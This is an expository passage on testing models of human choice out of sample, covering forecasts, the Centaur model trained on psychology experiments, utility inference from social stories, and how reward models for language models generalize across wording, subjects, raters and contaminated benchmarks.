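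Researchers who publish a forecast before the outcome exists cannot adjust their model to match the result. Todd and Wolpin could have consulted the experimental results at any time, so readers have to trust that they did not adjust the model until it agreed. Pathak and Shi published their forecasts before any parent had chosen under Boston's new plan, so they could not have fitted the models to the outcome or picked a flattering measure of success afterwards. A forecast published early can still be right by luck or because two errors cancel, and it can still be wrong because of bad inputs. Pathak and Shi already knew the outcome when they later put the actual applicants into the models, but they left the fitted preferences unchanged, so they had little room to improve the result by hindsight.

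## Models of choice trained on many experiments

The forecasts of rail travel and school choice came from models that were each built for one kind of decision. Some researchers instead fit one flexible model to choices from many problems or experiments, then check whether it predicts choices in problems unlike those it was fitted to. With enough variety, the model might learn what stays the same across problems. The comparison of 44 subject pools gives a reason to try this, since flexible methods predicted badly there mainly when the new lotteries differed from the ones they were fitted to.

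### Competitions and large sets of gambles

In 2017, the psychologist Ido Erev and colleagues described a competition based on this test. They first showed that 14 well-known anomalies, including Allais's, occur within one large family of problems in which people choose between two options. They then released people's choices in 90 of these problems and invited other researchers to submit models. The model that best predicted choices in a new random sample of problems, unseen by the entrants, would win.

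The twelve best entries were all variants of BEAST, the organizers' baseline model. BEAST assumes that people estimate an option's average payout quite well and also imagine a handful of possible outcomes, sometimes pessimistically and sometimes as if every outcome were equally likely. It reproduces the anomalies without a formula for distorting probabilities. Entries based on general-purpose machine learning did worse, but 90 problems is very little data for such methods. The test problems were new but came from the same family as the training problems.

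In 2021, Joshua Peterson and colleagues trained neural networks on a much larger dataset, which they built by collecting choices online for about 13,000 problems. *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (Oh and Gobet, 2026) reports that the networks captured regularities that all 21 existing theories had missed. The networks independently recovered the S-shaped utility curve of prospect theory, but they also showed that the value people assign to an option depends on the context. This makes it harder to apply a utility function to a new task, because a fixed function gives a prize the same value whatever else is on offer.

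Tobias Thomas and colleagues found in 2024 that networks trained on either this online dataset or laboratory data mispredicted choices from the other. Even when one gamble was at least as good as the other in every respect and better in some, the online choices were closer to an even split. This led Thomas and colleagues to suspect that people online chose more erratically, so they added structured random error to a network trained on laboratory data. The network then predicted the online choices better than any other model not trained on online data.

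For example, suppose 90% of people in a laboratory choose the better gamble. If a quarter of the people online choose at random and the rest behave like the laboratory group, 80% of the online group will choose it (0.75 × 90% + 0.25 × 50%). A network trained on the online choices will wrongly predict 80% for the laboratory, even though both groups value the prizes the same way. A larger sample of online choices would only make the 80% estimate more precise.

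### Centaur and its three tests

In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) extended the approach from gambles to psychology experiments in general. They wrote out 160 experiments as plain text, including what each participant saw and chose on every trial. The resulting dataset, Psych-101, contains about 10.7 million choices by 60,092 people in tasks ranging from gambling to memory and planning.

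Binz and colleagues then took Llama 3.1 70B, a large language model that Meta had trained on ordinary text, and trained it further (fine-tuned it) on these transcripts to produce Centaur. They kept Llama's 70 billion parameters fixed and trained only a set of added parameters, 0.15% as many. Only the participants' responses counted towards the training error.

Centaur's score is its average negative log likelihood per response, so lower is better. A score of 0.44 means the model typically gave the actual response a probability of e^(−0.44), or about 64%. The table compares Centaur with Llama before fine-tuning and with cognitive models that psychologists designed for particular tasks.

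| Test | Centaur | Llama | Cognitive models |
|---|---|---|---|
| New people, known experiments | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| Changed story | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Changed structure | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| New kind of task | 1.65 | 1.92 | none |

The first row is cross-validation because Binz and colleagues held out a tenth of the participants in each experiment. Centaur outperformed the cognitive models in all but one of the experiments where the researchers compared them.

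The test with a changed story used a task in which people make two choices in a row and learn from the rewards. In Psych-101 the choices are about spaceships that fly to planets with treasure, and in the new experiment they are about magic carpets. The underlying problem is the same, so this test mainly shows that Centaur doesn't depend on the original story.

The test of changed structure used a three-option bandit task, in which people choose repeatedly among options and learn the payoffs as they go. Psych-101 has no three-option bandits, but it has some with two options and some with more than three, so Centaur had been trained on tasks with both fewer and more options. The cognitive model is also a weak baseline here. Its score of 0.98 is only slightly better than the ln 3, or about 1.10, that results from giving each option an equal chance. Llama's 0.62 is a more useful comparison, and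 Centaur clearly beat that too.

The new kind of task was logical reasoning, which Binz and colleagues had deliberately kept out of Psych-101. The questions were based on the admission test for American law schools. Centaur still did better than Llama, the model it was fine-tuned from, but its score of 1.65 is poor in absolute terms. Questions on the real test have five possible answers, and giving each an equal chance would score ln 5, or 1.61. If the experiment's questions also had five answers, and the score covers only the choice of answer, Centaur did no better than equal chances would.

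Binz and colleagues also report that Centaur made good predictions in six experiments outside its training data, including ones on moral decisions and economic games. Centaur's uncertainty about a choice helped to predict how long people took to make it, although the model was trained only on the choices.

### Whether Centaur uses the task

When Centaur predicts a person's fiftieth choice, its input includes the previous forty-nine, so it could do well by copying the person's habits. Oh and Gobet describe two critical studies from 2025, by Xie and Zhu and by Liu and Ding, which reported that Centaur keeps most of its accuracy when experimenters remove the task instructions or leave only the history of choices. Each study covered only four experiments.

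Oh and Gobet repeated the test on 27 experiments, using eight smaller models that they had fine-tuned on Psych-101. They measured how much of a model's advantage over chance remains after a change to the text:

R = (ln k − NLL_changed) / (ln k − NLL_original).

Here k is the number of possible responses and NLL is the negative log likelihood. With two responses, ln k is 0.69. If a change worsens the NLL from 0.45 to 0.50, R is 0.19/0.24, or about 0.8. An R of 0 means the model does no better than chance.

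Without the instructions, R averaged 0.84. It fell to −0.12 when Oh and Gobet also replaced the details of what people saw and won with phrases such as "some points", and to −0.26 when they left little more than the choices. So the models use what participants saw, and copying earlier choices cannot account for the models' accuracy. The small loss without instructions agrees with Liu and Ding's finding, though examples of earlier trials often make the rules clear anyway.

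A negative R means the models made confident, wrong predictions. Their training data contained no such text, so the odd wording may account for some of the loss. The test also doesn't show how well a model could predict if trained on choice histories alone. The evidence comes from models with at most 14 billion parameters, so it supports Centaur only indirectly.

Another of Oh and Gobet's tests is less open to these doubts, because it changed only the order of the earlier trials. In one experiment, people picked the odd one out of three objects, and each set of objects was unrelated to the last. Shuffling the trials hardly affected the fine-tuned models' predictions. In another experiment, each offer of money now or later depended on the person's previous answer, and shuffling did affect the predictions. A model that had learned the structure of the tasks should produce both results.

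*Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (2025) raises a different objection, that a model can predict people's next choices well but simulate their behavior poorly. In a simulation, the model continues from its own choices instead of a real person's, so it can't use the person's choices to correct its errors. In some runs of a learning task, Centaur never adapted after the better option switched without warning. It also struggled to reproduce people's tendency to explore more when they have more choices left to make. In a card-sorting test outside Centaur's training data, a model designed for the task predicted people's choices better than Centaur did.

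Binz and colleagues had called simulation a much stronger test, and they report that Centaur passed it. In the same exploration task, its simulated players earned about as much as people did (54.1 points against 52.8) and explored to a similar degree. The researchers also offer evidence that Centaur had learned something specific to people. In four economic games, it predicted human responses with 64% accuracy but an artificial player's responses with only 35%. This difference is a fair answer to the objection that Centaur would continue any sequence equally well. It does not explain the failures to adapt, and the two papers' findings on exploration still conflict.

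*Zenons Demon and the Denial of Domain-Generality for Transformer-Based Computational Models* (2026) goes further and disputes that Centaur performed different tasks at all. It argues that Centaur performed one task in all 160 experiments, predicting how a story about an experiment continues from its beginning. The paper accepts that Centaur may be good at this. Good continuations may be enough for forecasting, but the argument affects what counts as a new task. An experiment that a psychologist would call new may closely resemble a model's training data if that data includes thousands of transcripts in the same format. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) therefore asks researchers to examine the training data closely before they interpret scores on such experiments.

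### Larger models and new experiments

Oh and Gobet mainly asked how large such a model has to be. They fine-tuned fourteen models with between 135 million and 14 billion parameters, and concentrated on eight that they could compare fairly. On new people in the Psych-101 experiments, the eight scored between 0.509 and 0.537, and their reproduction of Centaur scored 0.524. A model with 0.6 billion parameters could match the reproduction if fine-tuning adjusted enough added parameters.

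On 18 experiments outside Psych-101, the same eight models scored between 0.788 and 1.033, a range almost nine times as wide. The table shows how much a tenfold increase in size improved the score in two model families.

| Models | Known experiments | New experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, before fine-tuning | 0.062 | 0.118 |
| Qwen3, after fine-tuning | 0.014 | 0.104 |
| Llama 3, before fine-tuning | 0.177 | 0.204 |
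| Llama 3, after fine-tuning | 0.026 | 0.172 |

Fine-tuning removed most of the larger models' advantage on known experiments but very little of it on new ones. A researcher who compared models by cross-validation would conclude that size hardly matters and might pick a small model, which would be a mistake if she wanted to predict the results of a new experiment.

The largest Qwen3 model before fine-tuning is a useful baseline because it had learned nothing from Psych-101. All fourteen fine-tuned models beat it on the known experiments, but only three did on the new ones. A large model that has learned from ordinary text can therefore do better on a new experiment than a small model fine-tuned on millions of recorded choices. Nobody has published scores for specialized cognitive models on the 18 experiments, so it is unknown how the language models compare with them.

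More participants would probably not help much. Oh and Gobet repeatedly doubled the data from the same 160 experiments, and their largest model improved less each time, by 0.016 at the first doubling and by 0.008 at the fourth. They suspect that a wider range of experiments would help more, but they kept the range constant and so could not test this.

### One person's choices on different tasks

Psych-101 does not link the same person's choices across experiments, so Centaur could not learn how someone's behaviour in one task relates to their behaviour in another. For *Cross-Centaur*, Asano, Suganuma and colleagues (2026) collected data that include these links. Each of their 601 participants did six of twelve tasks, in two of four categories: bandits, trade-offs involving risk or delay, "structure" tasks such as learning to classify figures, and social tasks such as dividing money with a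 stranger.

Cross-Centaur is a language model with 8 billion parameters that was first fine-tuned on Psych-101, as a smaller version of Centaur. It was then trained further to predict a person's choices on one task from a description of that task and the person's record on another.

**New people.** Asano and colleagues trained Cross-Centaur on about 80% of the participants and tested it on the rest. When it predicted one task from another, it scored between 0.04 and 0.08 better than their version of Centaur in every category. But only Cross-Centaur had trained on these twelve tasks, which might explain its advantage. To test whether the person's own record mattered, Asano and colleagues replaced it with another participant's record on the same task. The table shows how much better Cross-Centaur scored with the right person's record.

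| Category of predicted task | Record from the same task | From another task in the category | From another category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bandit | 0.042 | 0.028 | 0.002 |
| Trade-off | 0.130 | 0.075 | 0.002 |
| Structure | 0.014 | 0.004 | 0.000 |
| Social | 0.121 | 0.036 | 0.005 |

A person's behaviour in one gamble or choice about delay helps to predict their behaviour in others of the same category. It barely helps across categories, and the model predicted behaviour in bandit tasks slightly better with no record of the person's behaviour. Similarly, Alcoa employees' choices of health and drug cover were correlated, but their retirement investments had little relation to either.

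The figures may understate what the categories have in common, because Cross-Centaur is also given the person's earlier choices in the task it is predicting. After a few of those, an old record from another task adds less. But a test without this complication gave no better results. Asano and colleagues trained a simple classifier to predict whether a person would score above the median on measures such as risk taking, using the model's internal state before it was given any choices from the new task. For trade-off tasks, the classifier was right 75% of the time when the record came from the same category and 48% of the time, about the same as chance, when it came from another.

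**New tasks.** In a second test, Asano and colleagues left each of the twelve tasks out of the further training in turn, then predicted choices on it after training on the other eleven. Cross-Centaur beat their version of Centaur on nine tasks, but the average gain over all twelve was only about 0.006. It did worse on three, one of which was a plain choice between two lotteries with stated odds. Asano and colleagues acknowledge that the gains are smaller for new tasks than for new people, but the same task-by-task comparison also gives an average gain of about 0.006 for new people, which makes the difference less clear.

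### One set of weights for six experiments

None of these language models contains a utility function that researchers could extract and reuse. Chen, Thomas and colleagues (2026) started from an explicit utility function in *Inverse planning of social interactions in relationships*. Their 1,554 participants read short stories about two people and judged what the pair's behaviour revealed. For example, two people at a food truck might share a burrito by taking turns biting it, and participants judged how much the pair wanted the food, how close their relationship was, or how hard it would have been to get a knife.

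In the model, an observer assumes that the pair choose among their options by the logistic rule, with the utility of an action a given by

U(a) = w_v · d · g(a) − w_e · effort(a) − w_d · risk(a) · (1 − I)^γ.

Here d is how much they want the outcome and g(a) is how fully the action achieves it. Risk(a) is how far the action exposes them to each other, and I is the intimacy of their relationship, from 0 to 1. The w's are the weights on desire, effort and discomfort, and γ sets how quickly intimacy reduces the discomfort. The observer then uses the action to infer whatever the story left out.

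Suppose that eating the burrito gives the pair a utility of 1.5. Fetching a knife subtracts 1.5, and biting from the same burrito subtracts 2 in a formal relationship and nothing in an intimate one. Leaving without food has a utility of 0.

1. In a formal relationship, biting has a utility of −0.5, and cutting the burrito or leaving has 0. The pair will bite with a probability of about 23%.
2. In an intimate relationship, biting has a utility of 1.5 and the others still have 0. The probability is about 69%.
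3. An observer who thought both relationships equally likely, and then sees the pair bite, should believe that they are intimate with a probability of 69/(69 + 23), or 75%.

If a knife had been within reach and taken no effort to use, the same calculation would give 82%, because the pair would have had less reason to bite unless they were close. Participants' judgments shifted in the same direction.

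Four of the experiments were about food. The other two involved things like sharing a sleeping bag or letting someone use an unlocked phone. Chen and colleagues fitted the weights and γ to the food experiments and applied them unchanged to the other two. The model's predictions correlated at 0.977 with participants' average judgments, compared with 0.988 for weights fitted to the new experiments. They also fitted one set to all six experiments, which reduced the log likelihood on left-out stories by only 0.06 per participant compared with separate weights for each. In the three experiments about relationships, removing the discomfort term reduced it by 2.2 to 4.5.

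Sharing the weights caused a larger loss than average in one experiment, where participants judged both desire for food and how hard it was to avoid contact. The loss there was 0.27, close to the 0.34 that the discomfort term contributed in that experiment.

The test was also less strict than it sounds, because Chen and colleagues re-estimated the parameters that describe the observer in each experiment. One of these, α, sets how strongly the observer draws conclusions from an action, and adjusting it can partly make up for wrong weights. For example, when two of the experiments were fitted separately, the weights on effort were 1.93 and 0.21 and the values of α were 2.96 and 27.03, so the weight times α was about 5.7 in both. A shared set of weights can therefore do well even if the data barely constrain the individual weights. Chen and colleagues' preregistered plan also did not include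 the cross-experiment analysis.

### What the tasks had in common

Chen and colleagues wrote two matching sets of stories, one involving a burrito and the other an unlocked phone. In every story, two people could give something up, get it safely with extra effort, or get it easily by making themselves vulnerable to each other. The weights carried over between stories that posed the same trade-off with different objects.

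Chen and colleagues also needed common units to apply the food weights to the phone, as an economist does when linking a person's utilities for money and for holidays. They had a language model rate the effort and risk of every action on a scale from 0 to 6. If it had rated every invasion of privacy twice as high as participants would, the food weights would have predicted choices about the phone badly, even if participants weighed discomfort the same way in both cases. The successful transfer is therefore evidence for the ratings and the weights together.

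It is harder to identify what Centaur transferred from its training data to new tasks. The magic carpets posed the same problem as the spaceships, and the training data included bandits with fewer and with more than three options, so shared structure could explain the success on both the magic carpets and the three-option bandit. Logical reasoning had the least in common with the training data, and Centaur's score there was the least impressive. To test how far such a model generalizes, researchers could leave whole families of experiments, such as all bandits, out of training and measure how quickly its predictions for them get worse as the remaining experiments become less similar to those left out.

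Chen and colleagues' weights also describe the utilities that participants attribute to other people, because the participants never made the burrito-sharing choices themselves. Asking the same participants to make those choices would test whether the weights predict their own behaviour.

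## Reward models judged on unfamiliar comparisons

The raters who supply data for a reward model pick the better of two responses to a prompt, usually written by language models, much as the participants who read about the shared burrito judged other people's behaviour. A reward model fitted to the raters' picks needs the same kind of test as an inferred utility function.

### From picks to scores

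The model gives each response a score r. The scores determine how likely a rater is to prefer response A to response B:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B))).

The reward model uses the logistic choice rule with T fixed at 1. If one response scores 1 higher than the other, the probability that the rater picks it is 1/(1 + 0.37), or 73%. A difference of 2 gives 88%. Training reduces the average negative log likelihood of the raters' picks, which is also the error measure used to score Centaur. If A's score is higher by 1, the error is 0.31 when the rater picked A and 1.31 when she picked B. Because the model computes its scores from the text, it can also score responses that nobody has compared.

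Like utilities, the scores have an arbitrary zero, and each prompt can have its own, because raters only compare responses to the same prompt. Von Neumann and Morgenstern derived the spacing between utilities from choices among gambles, while a reward model derives the spacing between scores from how often raters pick one response over another. If raters pick A over B 73% of the time and B over C 73% of the time, the formula predicts that they will pick A over C 88% of the time, but the actual rate can differ.

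An inferred utility function usually describes one person, but a reward model pools many raters. A 73% preference for A could mean that each rater picks A 73% of the time, or that 73% of raters always pick A and the rest never do, and the formula doesn't distinguish the two. Pooling can also create preferences that no set of scores fits. Suppose a third of raters rank three responses A > B > C, another third B > C > A, and the rest C > A > B. Two thirds then prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. Each rater is consistent, but the best-fitting scores are all equal, so the model predicts 50% for every pair.

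The scores also apply to the texts themselves rather than the results of following their advice. A rater who compares two answers about treating a rash doesn't see whether either treatment works. If a confident but wrong answer reads better to her, it will get the higher score, even though she would want the patient to recover.

### What can be new about a comparison

The usual test score is accuracy, the share of comparisons left out of the fit in which the model scores the rater's pick higher. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, count a tie as half correct, so guessing scores 50%. Accuracy depends only on the order of the scores. A model that gives the rater's pick a 51% probability gets the same credit as one that gives it 99%, so high accuracy is no evidence that the gaps between scores are the right size.

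Testing a reward model on unseen comparisons from the same collection as its training data is cross-validation, and those comparisons may still resemble the ones it was trained on. A more demanding test may change the prompts, the systems that wrote the responses, the subject matter, the raters, or their standard for judging. For example, the raters may favour brevity where earlier raters favoured detail.

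Some of these changes can reduce a reward model's accuracy more than others. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), a survey, cites an experiment in which a reward model's accuracy was 72.3% on familiar kinds of prompts and responses. It fell to 70.29% when the experimenters translated the prompts into other languages, and to 65.69% when they replaced some words in the responses with random ones. But random words can make a good response worse, so in some of those pairs the originally preferred response may no longer have been the better one.

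### The same answer in different words

Razin and colleagues compared two kinds of reward model that respond very differently to a change of wording. Both start from a language model, which reads text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and converts it into a long list of numbers called a hidden representation. An explicit reward model has a separate scoring layer, which computes the score as a weighted sum of these numbers. An implicit reward model uses the language model directly. Its score for a response y to a prompt x is

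r(x, y) = β · ln( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ),

where π(y|x) is the probability that the trained language model would write y, π_ref(y|x) is the same probability before training, and β is a fixed scale. A popular training method called direct preference optimization (DPO) produces such models. The two kinds can share the same language model, data and error formula, but earlier researchers had found that implicit models usually predicted unseen comparisons less well.

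Suppose, for example, that a language model answers a question with "Yes" or "No" with a probability of 30% each, and with "Sure" or "Nope" with a probability of 20% each. Raters prefer "Yes" to "No", so training triples the weight of "Yes" and divides the weight of "No" by three. Once the probabilities are rescaled to add up to 100%, "Yes" has 64%, "No" has 7%, and "Sure" and "Nope" have 14% each. With β = 1, "Yes" now scores 0.76 and "No" scores −1.44. But "Sure" and "Nope" both score −0.34, so the scores don't show which of them is better, and "Sure" is marked down even though it means the same as "Yes".

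An explicit model instead learns which numbers in the hidden representation distinguish "Yes" from "No". If "Sure" has a representation similar to that of "Yes", its score rises too. Razin and colleagues prove a general version of this for one-token responses, assuming that training leaves the hidden representations unchanged. The implicit model's accuracy on new tokens stays at exactly 50%, however long training lasts. The explicit model can rank new tokens correctly if their representations are arranged like those of the training tokens.

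Implicit models can do worse than chance on longer responses. In one experiment, Razin and colleagues wrote four responses that agreed with a statement and four that disagreed, then trained explicit and implicit models to prefer agreement. Both ranked the original responses perfectly. On paraphrases of these responses, the explicit models were still right every time, but the implicit models were right only about 2% of the time. The implicit models had learned to prefer particular words, and when the wording changed, they almost always preferred disagreement.

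Implicit models can learn to recognize good responses without learning to write them. Razin and colleagues showed this with a puzzle whose solutions are easy to check but hard to find. The task was to find a round trip through a network that visits every point exactly once. The implicit models recognized correct trips in 99.3% of new comparisons, compared with 98.0% for the explicit models, but never produced a correct trip themselves. The gap between the two kinds of model therefore isn't explained by the difficulty of learning to write good responses as well as recognize them, as some researchers had suggested.

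They then trained both kinds of reward model on realistic data, starting from six language models with about 1 to 8 billion parameters. The table gives average accuracy.

| Training data | Test data | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| General chat | New chat comparisons | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| General chat | Chat, paraphrased or translated responses | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| General chat | Maths and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
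| Maths | New maths comparisons | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| Maths | Maths from another source, worded differently | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| Maths | Chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

Explicit models did better than implicit ones when the wording changed, but among models trained on chat, implicit models did better when the subject changed to maths and code. Razin and colleagues leave the reason open. Their evidence therefore supports the claim that implicit models are poor at recognizing familiar content in unfamiliar words, which is narrower than their paper's title suggests. The maths results also show that high accuracy in cross-validation may not carry over to other subjects. Both kinds of model, when trained on maths, were right about 97% of the time on new comparisons from the same source but did little better than chance on chat and code.

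### Another collection with the same aim

In practice, new comparisons often differ from the training data in several ways at once. Le, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, trained reward models on one collection of comparisons and tested them on others with the same broad aim, either helpfulness or harmlessness. The collections differ in their prompts, response style and labelling instructions. Before training, the researchers replaced the original labels with those of a smaller "teacher" model that had learned from a separate part of the same collection. This imitates people supervising systems more capable than themselves.

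They measured how many percentage points more accurate the larger model was than its teacher, first on new comparisons from the training collection and then on the other collections. The two results could differ greatly. One method trained on a collection called HelpSteer3 was 9.95 and 6.25 points more accurate than the teacher on two other collections but 15.67 points less accurate on HelpSteer3 itself. A researcher who chose between methods by cross-validation would have rejected it. This method uses principles that the larger model writes out before the teacher labels a comparison, which may make the result less dependent on the peculiarities of one collection.

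Le and colleagues' method adds a penalty during training if the model's hidden representations move far from their original values. If these representations carry meaning from one wording to another, as in Razin and colleagues' account, preserving them should help. The method was best or tied for best in 41 of 60 comparisons with the other methods. However, one model trained on HelpSteer3 was 2.61 points worse than its teacher on one collection, although it beat its teacher by 0.33 points on HelpSteer3 and by 4.69 on another collection.

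These are differences from the teacher, so a large gain may still leave a model with low accuracy. They also don't show which change caused a failure. For example, the helpfulness collections include Anthropic's, rated by humans, and UltraFeedback, rated by an AI system. A model that transfers badly between them may be sensitive to changes in the prompts, the responses or the judge.

### A different standard for each prompt

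*RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) tests whether a reward model can change its standard when the prompt calls for it, whereas most tests count one response as better for everybody. Its 1,097 instances cover chat, writing, reasoning and safety.

1. They chose a question from existing data, such as what armed robbery is.
2. Language models wrote four responses in clearly different styles. The styles vary on five scales, such as formality and conciseness, with five levels each, and any two of the four differ by at least eight levels in total.
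3. For each response, a language model wrote a new prompt that this response suits best. A terse, formal definition of armed robbery goes with a request from someone preparing legal documents, and a long, casual explanation goes with a request for a talk to teenagers.
4. Language models paraphrased each prompt twice, which gives twelve prompts per instance.

A reward model succeeds on a prompt if it ranks the matching response above the other three. Guessing would succeed 25% of the time. A model that ignored the prompt and always preferred the same response would also score exactly 25%, because each response is the right one for a quarter of the prompts. A general sense of quality therefore doesn't help, which makes this a good test of whether a model adapts to the prompt.

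Zhou and Li tested 24 reward models, counting a language model once for each way they used it to score responses. The best, a Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters that ranked all four responses at once, picked the right one 49.27% of the time. Skywork-Reward-V2, an explicit reward model with only 8 billion parameters, reached 49.16%. When the Skywork model compared the right response with one wrong response at a time, it was correct 69.97% of the time. Some gap between pairs and sets of four is unavoidable because the right response in a set of four has to win three comparisons, though Zhou and Li treat the gap as a further weakness. If the model's errors in the three comparisons were independent, it would pick the right response only 0.70³, or 34%, of the time.

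Some models did far worse than chance. A language model that graded each response from 1 to 10 picked the right one 9.59% of the time, probably because whole-number grades often tie and Zhou and Li count a tie as a failure. Razin and colleagues give half credit for ties, which would have raised the model's score in pairwise comparisons with the same grades.

Paraphrasing the prompts changed the rankings of one of the two best models much more than the other's. The Skywork model ranked the four responses in the same order for all three versions of a prompt 57.95% of the time, but the larger Qwen3 model did so only 16.34% of the time. These figures exaggerate the practical difference, since a model that swaps its third and fourth choices counts as inconsistent even if it picks the right response every time. Zhou and Li also shuffled the responses before the Qwen3 model ranked them, so the order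 of presentation may account for some of the changes. A model can also be consistent without being accurate. Two implicit models kept the same order 56% and 59% of the time but picked the right response only about 30% of the time, as one would expect if their rankings depended little on the prompt.

The best score is well above chance and well below perfect, but it is hard to say how good that is for a model that must predict people, because Zhou and Li report no human score. Language models wrote the prompts and responses, and other language models checked that they matched. Zhou and Li inspected a fifth of the instances by hand. If people given the legal prompt would often choose a different response from the one the test counts as correct, part of the models' apparent error is disagreement with the test's designers.

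### When the test was in the training data

A test that researchers describe as new may contain comparisons a model has already trained on. In *OPENREWARD*, Hu, Shi and colleagues (2025) checked for this on RewardBench, a widely used set of test comparisons. They found that its test cases overlapped substantially with the training data of two rival reward models, JudgeLRM and RM-R1, but only minimally with the training data of their own model.

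Even moderate overlap between training and test data can inflate a score. Suppose a test has 1,000 comparisons, 300 of which were in a model's training data. If the model is right on 95% of those and 65% of the others, its overall accuracy is 74%, nine points higher than its accuracy on new comparisons.

Hu and colleagues looked for overlap because their model's lead seemed smaller on RewardBench than elsewhere. Overlap could explain the results for JudgeLRM, which their model led by 7.1 points on another benchmark, PandaLM, but by only 3.2 on RewardBench. It explains the results for RM-R1 less well, because their model's lead there was larger on RewardBench (9.3 points) than on PandaLM (6.7). They also conclude that their model succeeds by generalizing rather than memorizing. The minimal overlap makes memorizing unlikely, but unlike its rivals, the model also uses search tools to look up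 evidence, so its lead has several possible causes. Removing the overlapping comparisons and scoring every model on the rest would be a more direct test.

A test can share too much with the training data even if no comparison appears in both. Hu and colleagues made their training pairs by having a language model answer each question with and without a relevant document, and labelled the answer written with the document as better. The larger version of their model was right on 91.3% of new pairs made the same way, compared with 79.4% on PandaLM and 77.7% on RewardBench. Those benchmarks may be harder, but the model could also have learned how answers written with a document tend to look. When Hu and colleagues trained RM-R1 further on their pairs, without search tools, its accuracy on such pairs rose from 54.2% to 68.0%.

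### How disagreement limits accuracy

Even a perfect model cannot predict every pick if raters disagree. Let q be the share of raters who prefer the first of two responses, and suppose that the label in the test data is the pick of one rater chosen at random. The best a model can do is to side with the majority, so the highest accuracy it can expect is

the average of max(q, 1 − q) over all comparisons.

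For example, if raters split 90 to 10 on half of the comparisons and 60 to 40 on the other half, the limit is 75%. A model that is 72% accurate then gets 22 of the possible 25 points above guessing, or 88%, by the same reasoning as the completeness score for lotteries. If raters split 95 to 5 on every comparison, the limit is 95%, and the same 72% is only 22 of 45 points, or 49%. Without the limit, a reader cannot tell whether the explicit models' 75.2% on new chat comparisons was mediocre or nearly perfect.

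Researchers often report how frequently two raters agree, but a model can agree with a rater more often than that without superhuman insight. In the example with splits of 90 to 10 and 60 to 40, two random raters agree 82% of the time on the first kind of comparison and 52% on the second, or 67% overall. A model that always picks the majority's choice would agree with a rater 75% of the time. The agreement rate between raters also doesn't determine the limit on a model's accuracy. With 67% agreement, the limit is 67% if raters agree completely on 34% of the comparisons and split evenly on the rest, but about 79% if they split about 79 to 21 on every comparison. Researchers need several ratings of the same pairs to narrow this range.

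The highest accuracy a reward model can reach also depends on the rule for turning ratings into labels. If each label is the majority choice of a large group, a model can in principle reach 100% even when many raters dissent, but its accuracy then measures only how well it predicts majorities. Removing the pairs on which raters disagree also raises the limit, but leaves out the comparisons on which people's preferences differ most. Reports of accuracy should therefore include the raters' agreement and the labeling rule.

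The limit applies to models that see only the prompt and the responses. If raters disagree because some consistently like short answers and others like long ones, a model that knows who is judging can do better. If the same rater gives different answers on different days, knowing her identity will help less. Asking raters to repeat some comparisons would help to distinguish these cases. Instructions do not remove all the differences. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, cite research in which raters had wide discretion in interpreting principles such as helpfulness and often judged differently. (RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the usual name for training an AI system on human judgments.)

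### Teaching people to judge as the model assumes

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues studied another source of error, the assumption about what people compare when they judge. Different assumptions are often equivalent when people judge two answers to a single prompt, but they can differ sharply when people judge a series of actions, such as the steps an AI system takes in a long task.

Suppose a vehicle in a game loses 1 point for each move, gains 1 for a coin and gains 50 for reaching its goal. Two paths start six moves from the goal, and each is three moves long. The first picks up the only coin but leads away from the goal, and the second heads straight for the goal.

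1. The usual assumption is that people compare the points collected so far, called the partial return. The first path has −3 + 1 = −2 and the second has −3. The logistic rule therefore predicts that 73% will prefer the first.
2. An alternative is that people compare regret, the points that a path has thrown away compared with the best possible play. After the first path, the vehicle is nine moves from the goal and can finish with at most −2 + 50 − 9 = 39 points. After the second it can still finish with 44, the most possible from the start. The regrets are 5 and 0, so fewer than 1% should prefer the first path.

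If people judge by regret but an analyst assumes they judge by partial return, she will infer from their choice of the second path that they dislike coins. The scores fitted to these choices would be wrong even though the people know exactly what they want.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried to change how people judge, rather than look for a more realistic assumption about their judgments, which is the usual remedy. They told every participant the value of each object in the game, so the researchers knew the true rewards and could check what a model learned from the judgments. In their main training experiment, ten people learned to judge by partial return, ten learned to judge by regret, and ten received no training in either. Trainees calculated the relevant quantity, practised with feedback and learned which considerations to ignore. Each person then compared 50 pairs of paths. Each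 trained group followed the rule it had learned significantly more closely than the untrained group did.

To see whether the training carried over, the researchers taught new groups of ten with the same vehicle game, then asked them to judge paths in a space game with different rewards. People trained in partial return still followed it significantly more closely than an untrained group did, but people trained in regret did not follow regret any more closely. The researchers suspect fatigue, because regret is harder to calculate. On a scale from 1 to 7, people trained in regret rated the difficulty of staying focused at 2.4, compared with 1.2 for the other trained group. The untrained group's choices also already matched regret fairly closely, which left less room for improvement.

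These results are tentative because the groups were small and each person's 50 answers are not independent, so the significance tests probably overstate how certain the effects are. Following the rule more closely did not always give a better model. In the space game, reward functions fitted to either trained group's picks led to near-best play more often than those fitted to the untrained group's. In the original game, training in partial return made the fitted reward functions worse, even though people had followed the rule closely.

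Changing only the question had weaker effects. Asking which path had "better immediate outcomes" moved people slightly but significantly towards partial return. Asking which reflected "better decision-making" had no significant effect on how closely they followed regret. In a version of the game with random events, a question designed to promote a third rule significantly increased agreement with regret instead.

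The best argument for training judges is that no way of asking people what they prefer is neutral. Lichtenstein and Slovic's experiments showed this when people's choices conflicted with the prices they gave. An analyst who trains the judges at least knows which rule they were trying to follow. Training may also reduce disagreement caused by different readings of the question. It doesn't have to change what the judges want. In the path-comparison experiments, the value of each object stayed the same, and only the way of comparing paths changed.

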